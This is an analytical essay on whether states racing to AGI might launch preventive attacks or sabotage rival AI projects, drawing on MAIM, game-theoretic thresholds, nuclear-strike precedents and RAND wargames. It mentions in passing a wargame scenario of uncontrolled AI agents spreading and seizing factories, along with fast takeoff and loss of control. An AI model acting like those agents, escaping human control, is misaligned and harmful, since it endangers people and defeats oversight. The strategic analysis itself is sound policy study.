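Now suppose that from the second year on, one state will have a 90 percent chance of winning. The territory will have 90 left to yield, so a war would be worth 0.1 × 90 − 10 = −1 to the weaker state. Since the weaker state would do better to give up the whole territory than to fight, the stronger state can demand all of it. Even if the weaker state keeps everything the territory yields in the first year, it gets only 10 from peace, compared with 40 from attacking immediately. The rising state would promise to go on sharing, since it would also be better off with 50 than with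 40, but nothing would make it keep the promise once it was stronger.

Neither state in this example is aggressive or misinformed, and better diplomacy would help only if it produced a promise that would still hold after the shift in power. A state about to get AGI would have the same trouble assuring its rivals that it would use AGI kindly.

The weaker state loses everything here because it has no other way to hurt the stronger one. Suppose instead that its nuclear weapons stop the stronger state from demanding more than 60 percent of each later year's yield. The weaker state can then expect 5 in the first year and 4 in each of the next nine, for a total of 41. That is slightly better than war, so it waits. Fearon's two arguments are therefore consistent. If AGI can't take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate, as he argues in the newer one, the commitment problem between nuclear powers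 is much smaller than talk of a decisive advantage suggests.

Instead of promising restraint afterwards, a rising state could also slow its rise, which a rival might be able to check. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled a version of this in *Known Unknowns* (2014). If rivals can see a military build-up perfectly, the threat of preventive war is enough to stop it. If a state can arm in secret, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a state that wasn't arming, and Debs and Monteiro give Iraq in 2003 as an example.

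This result supports the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that a threat of sabotage can restrain a project without anyone carrying it out, but only if rivals can see what the project is doing. If they have poor intelligence about the project, being able to sabotage it effectively makes them more likely to attack even when it is harmless.

### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

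*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this theory to AGI in the most detail. RAND published a later version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash leave aside whether anyone will build AGI and ask what the political consequences would be if rapid progress continued. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes the four variables they think matter most in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

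1. *The expected shift in power.* A preventive attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that will leave it open to predation by a hostile rival. The speed and permanence of the shift matter as well as its size. Clark explains that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, states that are behind may feel they have time to catch up. If AI systems improve themselves and change the military balance very quickly, an attack becomes more likely. Mueller assumes that it will take more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely into major economies and militaries, which would favor waiting.

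2. *How well a preventive attack would work.* This depends heavily on how AGI develops. If it requires ever larger computing sites, the project may rely on a few that an attacker can find. For this case Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers. If the decisive step is a new algorithm, an attacker might have little to aim at.

3. *What the attack would cost.* The largest cost is the risk of retaliation and general war. A state might accept a high risk if it thought it would otherwise lose its independence, but there is no point in starting a war that would lead to the same result.

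4. *Whether conflict with the rival looks inevitable.* This includes both a future war and a future in which the rival makes excessive demands because it is stronger. Canada has lived beside a much stronger neighbor for generations, and it has no reason to attack first because it doesn't expect the United States to destroy it. The United States and China are on much worse terms. Mueller warns against assuming that their hostility will last unchanged, since both countries will have new leaders in the foreseeable future, probably before anyone has AGI.

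An attack is most likely, they conclude, if leaders believe that AGI will bring both explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Leaders might then gamble on war rather than wait, but only if they believe all of the following: that the shift will be decisive and irreversible, that the enemy is bent on destroying them, that force can prevent this, and that the attack won't lead to general war.

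Burdette and Demelash conclude from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Although the state that is behind has more to fear, a state that already has AGI knows that the technology works, while a state trying to stop its rival from building it has to gamble on a prediction that it will. The state with AGI may also have better ways to find targets and block retaliation. The article in Lawfare describes the same temptation for a country that could use AGI to win a war now but expects its rivals to have it soon.

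The nuclear precedent is reassuring. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from getting them. According to *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were among those who favored a strike, but American leaders held back because the consequences would have been so extreme. However, this is only one case, and the American arsenal was small at first. A monopoly on AGI might also look more useful to the state that held it.

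### A threshold for attack

The four variables interact, and a small inequality shows how. It is invented for illustration, and so are the numbers. An attack pays if

*s* × *q* × *L* > *K*.

Here *q* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage, and *L* is the attacker's loss if that happens. An attack would remove a share *s* of that chance, and *K* is the loss the attacker expects from retaliation. The first and fourth variables in the framework affect *q* and *L*, the second affects *s*, and the third affects *K*.

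Suppose *L* is 100, *s* is 0.5 and *K* is 20. The leader should then attack only if 50*q* > 20, which means *q* must be above 0.4. If the rival disperses its project and *s* falls to 0.2, the condition becomes 20*q* > 20. Attacking is then never worthwhile, because *q* is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

| Situation | *s* | *L* | *K* | Attack pays if *q* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
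| Concentrated project | 0.5 | 100 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Dispersed project | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | 1 (never) |
| Dispersed project, much greater loss | 0.2 | 300 | 20 | 0.33 |
| Covert sabotage of a dispersed project | 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Concentrated project, war already under way | 0.5 | 100 | 5 | 0.1 |

As the third row shows, dispersal may not deter a leader who thinks that defeat would be three times as bad. But this depends on *K* staying the same. If the main cost of attacking is a risk of general war, and the leader thinks such a war would be as bad as domination by the rival, then *K* equals *e* × *L*, where *e* is the chance that the attack leads to that war. *L* appears on both sides and cancels out, leaving

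*s* × *q* > *e*.

With *s* at 0.5 and *q* at 0.4, attacking is better than waiting only if the chance of general war is below 20 percent. If *s* falls to 0.2, the limit is 8 percent. These limits stay the same however much the leader fears the rival's AGI, as long as the leader fears general war equally.

The fourth row may explain part of the disagreement between Burdette and Demelash, who rate preventive war as unlikely, and the proponents of MAIM, who expect sabotage to be routine. Planting a hidden flaw in a rival's training code might remove only a fifth of the danger, but it could be worth trying at a *q* of 0.1 if retaliation is unlikely. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a single US–China interaction and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. He also extends the model to include dangers such as misuse and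 loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation.

Timing complicates the choice because *q* tends to rise over time while *s* falls. Early on, a project may depend on a few sites and an attack might remove much of the danger, but few leaders believe in the danger yet. Later the evidence is better, but the project's owner has copied the weights, trained more people and perhaps strengthened its defenses. Mazarr doubts that there will be a clear threshold for attack, or that intelligence will be good enough to recognize one. If he is right, *q* will rise gradually, and waiting another month will probably seem reasonable each time leaders consider an attack.

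### What leaders believe

The inequality uses leaders' estimate of the chance, which may be far from the real one. Mueller thinks that for deterrence and stability, the actual rate of progress toward AGI and its consequences matter less than what decision-makers expect them to be. In the first row of the table, a leader who puts *q* at 0.5 expects a gain of 25 from an attack that costs 20. If the real chance is 0.05, the leader has risked a war for an expected gain of only 2.5.

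RAND found some evidence for this in its "Two Moonshots" exercises, in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly turn to direct military conflict. Both results are suggestive, but the players had already accepted the premise of AGI, which real leaders may not, and real leaders' *q* could be close to zero.

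According to Rendall and colleagues, one of the main reasons to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over AI is that policymakers are likely to dismiss AGI as science fiction without concrete evidence or experience of it. The same complacency could lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of their own systems.

Clark warns that advisers who tell leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare, but could also bring them closer to the beliefs that make an attack attractive. Keeping quiet isn't a good answer, because leaders who discovered the stakes late would have little time to check what they had heard. It would be better to give them an estimate that includes the reasons AI might not give any state a decisive advantage. Leaders who hear only that the winner takes everything have a poor basis for deciding whether to attack or wait.

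Some American analysts have begun to discuss attacks openly. The South China Morning Post reported that Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, had urged the United States to prepare for extreme measures to stop China from getting AGI first. According to the passage reproduced in *Quick Luddite Notes*, these measures include espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers. Stokes wanted the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, and others to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Although he called for preparation rather than an attack, Chinese officials could still take his proposal as a reason to expect the United States to behave more aggressively if it had AGI.

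### Following or stealing instead of attacking

The inequality compares attacking with doing nothing, but a state that is behind has other choices. Mueller describes a "fast follower" strategy, under which China would let American firms take the risks and make the mistakes, then copy what worked. Its leaders might accept the United States reaching AGI first if they expected China to be better at using it. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private laboratory had built. This strategy would make espionage a priority, and an attack could be counterproductive because it would destroy the work China hoped to copy.

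Suppose that stealing the rival's results would remove 30% of the danger at a cost of 2, while attacking would remove 50% at a cost of 20. With *L* at 100, the attack is worth 50*q* − 20 and the theft 30*q* − 2. The attack is better only if *q* is above 0.9, whereas without the option of theft the threshold was 0.4. A leader who sees an 80% chance that the rival will gain a decisive advantage would therefore still prefer to steal.

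Security measures meant to protect a project could therefore make an attack more likely. If the United States made its models very hard to steal, China would lose its best alternative to an attack, and the threshold would fall from 0.9 back to 0.4. Katzke and Futerman add that such strict security would probably require extreme centralization, which would make the project more vulnerable to a single military attack. That vulnerability would raise *s* and lower the threshold further. Strong security still has benefits, since terrorists and criminals may also try to steal the models. A state that wants it would do well to harden several sites instead of moving everything to one.

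Katzke and Futerman think China might also refrain from attacking if it believed it was likely enough to win the race. They don't find this reassuring, because it would require a dangerously close race in which both sides put almost all their AI resources into superintelligence. But a state that doesn't expect to win may still wait if it expects coming second to be tolerable.

Many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, and China's leaders may also share that doubt. Delaney expects China to track American progress closely and competently, because American projects probably won't be secure enough to hide it. If the doubters were wrong, Chinese intelligence might find out fairly soon, but China's leaders would still have to believe what it reported.

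### Strikes on nuclear programs

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programs several times, for much the same reason that they might attack an AI project. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The raid ended Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that it also prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons program. Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later it was close to being able to build a bomb. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed did more to stop the program than the raid had.

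An Israeli attack on Syria in 2007 worked better. It destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret, apparently with North Korean help, and Syria didn't rebuild it. Much of the expertise behind the reactor was foreign, and Israel had one main target to hit.

Iran's program was much larger and older, and its scientists had spent decades learning to enrich uranium. Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025, hitting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow among other sites. Afterwards, international inspectors could no longer verify the location of Iran's stockpile of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Perry World House (2026) writes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce Tehran into negotiating the program away have not succeeded so far.

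These cases suggest that *s* depends on how much of a program an attacker can destroy by destroying buildings. *s* was high in Syria and much lower in Iran. Frontier AI lies somewhere between them, because its data centers are large and visible but its researchers and model weights could survive an attack. *s* could even be negative, as it arguably was in Iraq, if an attack makes the victim more determined. For example, a raid on American laboratories might be the one event that would persuade Congress to fund a government AGI program.

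A short delay is worth more in an AI race than it was in Israel's attack on Iraq's nuclear program, because it may be enough to let the attacker catch up. Israel wanted Iraq never to have a bomb, so a delay of a year or two was worth little by itself. To catch up, though, the attacker would have to keep its own AI project running, and that project would be an obvious target for retaliation.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

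Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when they were attacked, but Iran still retaliated. In June 2025 it fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. In March 2026, during a further conflict with the United States, it bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. So data centers are already military targets, although Iran wasn't trying to stop anyone from building AGI.

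Leaders have been much more cautious when the target was a stronger country. In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered acting against China's nuclear program and sounded out Moscow, but Khrushchev wasn't interested, and China tested its first bomb the following year. In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. China had by then tested a hydrogen bomb but had few ways to deliver one to Soviet cities. The Soviets didn't attack, even though China was far weaker than it is today.

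Having nuclear weapons doesn't protect a country from every attack on its territory. According to Perry World House, India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025, during a conflict that lasted only days. Neither side used nuclear weapons. A small raid on an AI project might end the same way, and a leader who expected that would estimate a much lower *K* than the size of the rival's arsenal suggests. But a small raid is unlikely to remove much of the danger. Repeating or enlarging it would raise *s* and give the victim more reason to think the attacker wanted to cripple it permanently.

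A state would also have a weaker excuse for attacking an AI project than for attacking a bomb program. Iran had accepted legal limits on its nuclear activities, so its attackers could at least accuse it of breaking them. No treaty forbids training a large model, and the data center that trains it may also serve banks, hospitals and online shops. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless.

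They are probably right about an attack in peacetime, when the attacker would have to accept the whole risk of war because of a forecast. The calculation changes if the two countries are already fighting. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector to coerce it or to weaken its economy and armed forces. The attacker would already have suffered much of the harm it would otherwise risk through retaliation, as in the last row of the table, so a leader who would never have started a war over AGI might decide to bomb the data centers.

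## Could a crisis push both sides to act first?

A state that fears its rival's AGI can decide each month to wait another month, but a crisis may take that option away. If Washington and Beijing were already in a standoff over Taiwan, each might come to think the other was about to sabotage its AI project and want to move first. Schelling showed how two sides that both prefer peace can end up at war this way. His game also applies to AI, but with different numbers.

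### The surprise-attack game with sabotage

In Schelling's game, a side should strike once it thinks the chance of an attack is above *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is what it loses by striking a rival that would have waited and *b* is the extra loss from being struck first. In the original game, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the threshold is two thirds.

Sabotaging an AI project may hurt the first mover much less than launching a nuclear strike would. A hidden flaw in a rival's training code kills nobody, and the rival may never find out who planted it. Suppose *a* is only 0.5 and nothing else changes. The threshold falls to 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. A government that sees a 40 percent chance of an attack can expect −2 from waiting and −1.9 from sabotaging its rival, so it sabotages. With the nuclear numbers, it would have expected −2.8 from striking, so it would have waited.

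But *b* probably wouldn't stay at 1. Destroying a missile in its silo prevents the victim from firing it, whereas ruining a training run leaves the victim's hackers and missiles untouched. If China spoiled an American training run on Monday, the United States could spoil a Chinese one on Friday with the same tools it would have used on Monday. Then *b* is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1, however few resources sabotage takes.

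A side that waited could lose its access to the rival's network. Hackers usually rely on security holes they found months earlier, and a government about to attack has reason to search its own systems first and close such holes. Waiting would be riskier still if the hackers were AI models running in the data centers under attack, or if the race were so close that the attacker could finish its own project before the other side retaliated.

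| Situation | *a* | *b* | Acting first pays if the chance of an attack is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear forces in the original example | 2 | 1 | two thirds |
| Covert sabotage, same penalty for going second | 0.5 | 1 | one third |
| Covert sabotage, victim can reply just as well later | 0.5 | 0 | 1 (never) |
| Covert sabotage, victim loses some of its access | 0.5 | 0.25 | two thirds |
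| Open missile attack on data centers | 10 | 1 | about 0.91 |
| Sabotage that leaves the attacker better off even if the rival would have waited | −0.5 | 1 | 0 (always) |

In the last row, a state that gains by slowing its rival will do so whether or not it expects an attack. This is why mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome in Root's model. When Root adds the possibility of preemptive strikes, the rivalry becomes even less stable.

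Jason Ross Arnold's article in AI Frontiers describes a "preemptive spiral". Each side reasons that if it appears close to superintelligence, the other will attack and defeat it, so it must attack first. That conclusion doesn't follow if the target is the rival's AI project, because hitting the project wouldn't stop the rival's attack. To do that, a state would have to hit the cyber units or missile forces that would carry it out. That would start an ordinary war, and the attacker would have to expect ordinary retaliation.

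The spiral is more plausible where AI projects and armed forces share networks. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the US military and run large AI data centers. American officials who found an intruder in one of these networks might not know whether the target was a training run or the military's ability to communicate. If they feared the second, they would face the incentives of a nuclear crisis, in which the side that acts second is much worse off.

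Fear of sabotage is more likely to lead to a careless AI release than to a war, at least directly. A commander who thinks the enemy is about to destroy his missiles can fire them, but the owner of a half-trained model can only hurry, for example by skipping tests or using the system before it is ready.

The same exposure gives the rival less reason to rush, because if it can sabotage the project next month, it doesn't have to do so today. That changes if the owner starts to hide or harden the project during a crisis, because the rival may then think it is about to lose its chance. A state that wants the resilience Frelinger and Mueller recommend would do better to build it when there is no crisis.

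### How far along is the rival?

A state deciding whether to wait also needs to know how close its rival is to a dangerous system. Arnold doubts either government could tell. Intelligence agencies can track chips, data centers and total compute, but he thinks new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

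A government could overestimate or underestimate a rival's progress. In one of Arnold's examples, American agencies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new architecture and respond too late.

A rough calculation shows how often an alarm might be false. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the rival has begun a dangerous project, and that the agencies would raise an alarm 80 percent of the time if it had and 20 percent of the time if it hadn't. After an alarm, the chance that the rival has begun the project is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.19), or about 17 percent. A second alarm of the same quality from an independent source would raise that chance to about 46 percent.

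In the earlier example of a preventive attack, bombing a concentrated project was worthwhile if the chance of a decisive advantage was above 40 percent. If every real alarm meant such an advantage, a government with those payoffs should hold off after one alarm and attack after two. Covert sabotage was worthwhile above 10 percent, so the government would use it after the first alarm, and roughly five in six of the projects it sabotaged would be harmless. False alarms are therefore most likely to trigger the responses with the least downside for the attacker.

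Getting a second, independent source is hard. Chip purchases, power use and satellite photographs of cooling equipment may all describe the same building, and a cloud service would produce the same evidence. A source inside the laboratory would add much more. But Arnold points out that spying to monitor a project looks the same as spying to steal from it, so each side has reason to shut out spies whose reports could reassure the other. A government might also spread false information to make its own progress look slower. If its rival found out, the rival would have little reason to believe later reassurances.

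The United States and China don't have equally good information about each other's AI work. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, many with lax security, so China has many laboratories to monitor but could also infiltrate many of them. Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which shows what they have already built, but he thinks their laboratories are much harder to infiltrate. The United States may therefore be more likely to act on poor information about work in progress.

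Finding a second source also takes time. Arnold worries about a fast takeoff, in which an AI system becomes superintelligent within "minutes, hours, or days", a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, expects AI research without human involvement to reach superintelligence in days to weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on projections of months to years. Delaney thinks a takeoff over months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. He concedes that a large algorithmic breakthrough could happen before China noticed, but he would find that surprising because progress has been fairly steady so far.

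A government that has had one alarm can look for a second before acting if it has months, but if it has only days, it must act on the 17 percent or lose the chance. This time pressure is a better reason to worry about fast takeoff than the preemptive spiral, because it applies even if neither side fears an attack.

### Does a threat of sabotage need a clear trigger?

Under MAIM, states would sabotage a rival's project when it becomes dangerous, so the proposal depends on their recognizing that moment. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticize MAIM partly for this reason. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the criticism is that poor intelligence about a rival's progress could lead to premature attacks, which could then escalate. Other critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines.

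Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States with poor information would be tempted to act early anyway, and a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. MAIM would at least give states an escalation ladder, regular talks and, later, verification.

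MAIM didn't create the intelligence problem, but it does call for states to prepare sabotage in advance and to use mild forms of it early, as signals. Preparation makes sabotage quicker and easier, so a state needs less evidence to find it worthwhile. The escalation ladder partly offsets this, because its first steps do little damage and a spoiled training run can usually be repeated. The bigger danger is the victim's response. A state that knows its project was harmless has no reason to read the sabotage as a warning about a line it never crossed.

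Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM has a red line at recursion (fully autonomous AI research), and that a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also affect what people do.

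The power grid is a poor comparison in one respect. The United States has never said exactly how large an attack would cross the line, but it would know if its grid went down. With recursion, even if the line is clear, a violation may be invisible because it happens inside a data center. It may also happen gradually, as a company hands over one research task after another to its models. A state can tolerate some vagueness about how its rival would respond, but doubt about whether the rival believes the line has already been crossed is much harder to tolerate.

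Hendrycks and Khoja suggest avoiding this by agreeing on earlier lines with a wider margin of safety once better monitoring exists. The most useful line in a crisis would be one that a state could prove it hadn't crossed, because a falsely suspected state otherwise lacks proof of its innocence. Whether inspectors could verify such a line depends on what they can count.

### Would a faster race be safer?

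The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter for Kreps and colleagues that if uncertainty about a rival's progress is the danger, a shorter period of uncertainty should be safer. She begins with Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, others can't tell whether its weapons are for defense or attack, and they assume the worst. AI makes a rival harder to judge, since there are no missiles to count and most progress is hidden in code and private data centers. Kreps calls the years before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone" and compares them to 1945–1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

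She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that governments can see some signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the scale of training. If so, she thinks a fast approach would be safer than a slow one. AGI might then help prevent wars. Leaders could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and states could run these simulations separately but with shared rules for testing them.

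Brundage, writing in the same volume, thinks speed is the problem. He predicts that by the end of 2027, unless people make a serious effort to prevent it, AI will do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. Companies are already cutting corners to keep up. In 2023 they sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as MAD and to get used to talking to each other, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

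He also worries about a "flash war". In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Automated military systems could escalate in the same way, each responding to the other's moves before anyone understood what was happening. People usually have hours or days to break the cycle of alert and counter-alert in Schelling's game, but machines might repeat it many times a minute.

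Whether a faster race is safer depends on how much it raises the yearly risk of war. Suppose that risk is 1 percent in each year of uncertainty. The total risk is then about 14 percent over fifteen years and about 5 percent over five, so Kreps is right if the yearly risk stays the same. But if racing through in five years raises the yearly risk to 3 percent, the total is again about 14 percent, and any higher yearly risk makes the faster race more dangerous. Nobody knows the real figures, but Brundage's examples are all reasons to expect the yearly risk to rise with speed.

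The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives. Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's, which suggests that the danger could continue.

Openness lowers the yearly risk at any speed, and this is the stronger half of Kreps's case. But her own historical example shows that while openness reassures the side that turns out to be ahead, a side that turns out to be far behind may take greater risks. By September 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviet Union had at most a few dozen long-range missiles, far fewer than Washington had feared. The news calmed the Americans, but Khrushchev now knew they had discovered his weakness. Many historians think this was one of his reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the following year.

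Simulations would help in a crisis if they corrected exaggerated fears. If a simulation showed that the United States was unlikely to attack, and Chinese leaders believed it, their estimate might fall below the threshold. But they would have to trust a system whose errors they couldn't easily check. And if the true chance of attack were high, an accurate forecast would push them over the threshold faster than a poor one. Kreps herself says that governments may treat simulation results as neutral truth and that errors may build up across several steps of a decision.

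She also admits that openness faces a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress loses out if its rival doesn't. A close race makes that problem worse. Fast, open progress may well be safer than slow, secret progress, but states under heavy competitive pressure seem more likely to be fast and secret.

### What happens in the exercises

RAND researchers have run hundreds of simulations of AI crises with people who might have to deal with real ones, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the usual format, ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and presents a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The group discusses the crisis and recommends a response. Then the situation changes, usually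 for the worse, and the group makes a new recommendation.

RAND ran the "Two Moonshots" scenario six times. In the first turn, players receive intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for help. Players couldn't tell whether either claim was true. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they thought "AGI" meant.

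The players who wanted an aggressive response, because they expected a first-mover advantage, were also more willing to consider options that could undermine crisis stability. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to counter its program or speed up the American one, while those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The same intelligence therefore led players to give opposite advice, so a rival would need to know who was advising Washington to predict its reaction.

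RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times, starting in spring 2025, to test how players react when they don't know who has attacked them. Of the 50 players across the four groups, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. The players first learn that a huge cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

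The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war and wanted to forestall further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If the cause was an uncontrolled AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Players thought that mobilizing against China would make that cooperation very difficult, so wrongly blaming China in the first week could prevent the right response in the second.

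Players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them toward more aggressive and preventive action. Schelling feared a similar mechanism, in which uncertainty itself becomes a reason to act. But players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible and would let an anxious government respond without threatening anyone, such as strengthening the defenses of military communications and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

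In both scenarios, the RAND players were all on the American side, and the organizers wrote China's part. The exercises show how one side's fears might grow, but they can't show two sides frightening each other. A board game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) comes closer, because its teams, typically four, play governments such as China and the United States as well as other key actors in the AI race. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. The game's developers say this concern has grown over time.

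These games can't show how likely such behavior is. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes exploratory games from analytic ones, whose designers control the variables and run the game often enough to test a hypothesis statistically. RAND's exercises are exploratory. Even if all four groups in a scenario had made the same choice, the true share of such groups that would do so could easily be as low as half. The groups also weren't random samples, and RAND adjusted the Robot Insurgency scenario slightly between runs. The exercises are good for finding questions that officials would ask but couldn't answer, and attribution is clearly one of them.

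An analytic version of Schelling's game would need two teams that can't see each other's deliberations. The designers could vary how visible each side's AI progress is and whether a sabotaged team can still retaliate, then count how often a team moves first. RAND has since built Breakwater, a game about the rivalry. RAND's *Abby Doll — Publications* lists a 2026 paper with an overview of the game and some initial observations on instability between the United States and China.

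### The incident channel

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, one believable message from Beijing in the first week might have changed the American response. The two governments have begun to set up a channel for such messages. When their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to create a channel for further talks, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after another summit. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange is due by November 2026, so as of early October the arrangement had no track record to judge.

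A message sent through such a channel reassures the other side only if an attacker would have been unlikely to send it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that after a cyberattack, American officials put the chance that China did it at 40 percent. A denial would barely change their estimate, because a guilty government would deny it too. If guilty governments issue denials 95 percent of the time and innocent ones always do, the estimate falls only to about 39 percent. Suppose instead that Beijing sends technical data that help American engineers stop the attack. If an innocent government would do this 80 percent of the time and a guilty one 10 percent, the estimate falls to about 8 percent.

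Brundage counts such steps among what arms controllers call confidence-building measures, which make a government's intentions easier to read without limiting its weapons. His examples are joint research on AI safety and control, talks between AI companies' safety teams, visits to each other's laboratories, and advance notice of major model releases or large jumps in capability. Advance notice has a close nuclear precedent in a 1988 agreement that requires the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to tell each other about launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead.

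Advance notice helps only if it reaches the people who would raise the alarm. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch, but the news never reached the Russian radar operators. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before they saw that the rocket was heading out to sea. A channel between two foreign ministries could fail in the same way if cyber units and AI laboratories weren't connected to it.

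In February 2023, China's defense ministry also refused a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country. An incident channel would be more convincing if both sides used it for minor accidents, when answering carries little risk.

Even a working channel may be too slow for Brundage's flash war, since the leaders would have no time to talk. He thinks governments would have to prepare well in advance, and in 2025 he saw no public evidence that they had. They could agree beforehand on limits to what automated systems may do without a person's approval. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement doesn't cover cyberattacks or conventional weapons, which a flash war would probably begin with.

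Brundage notes that the superpowers set up their nuclear hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed them they needed it. To keep it working, its operators still send each other test messages every hour.

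## Is racing to AGI a prisoner's dilemma?

A message through the incident channel might convince Washington that Beijing did not launch a particular cyberattack. Whether messages or inspections could also persuade either government to slow its AI program depends on why it is racing. Reassurance might be enough to slow the United States if it is racing mainly because it expects China to race, but not if it would race even after China had convincingly stopped.

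### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if neither does. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950, and its name comes from a story about two suspects questioned separately. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the rival's are symmetric.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
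| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 1 |

Each side scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would get if both held back. Reassurance doesn't help in this game, because a state does better by racing even when it is certain its rival will hold back. To work, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing states that break it.

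Changing the 4 to a 2 produces a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses these payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

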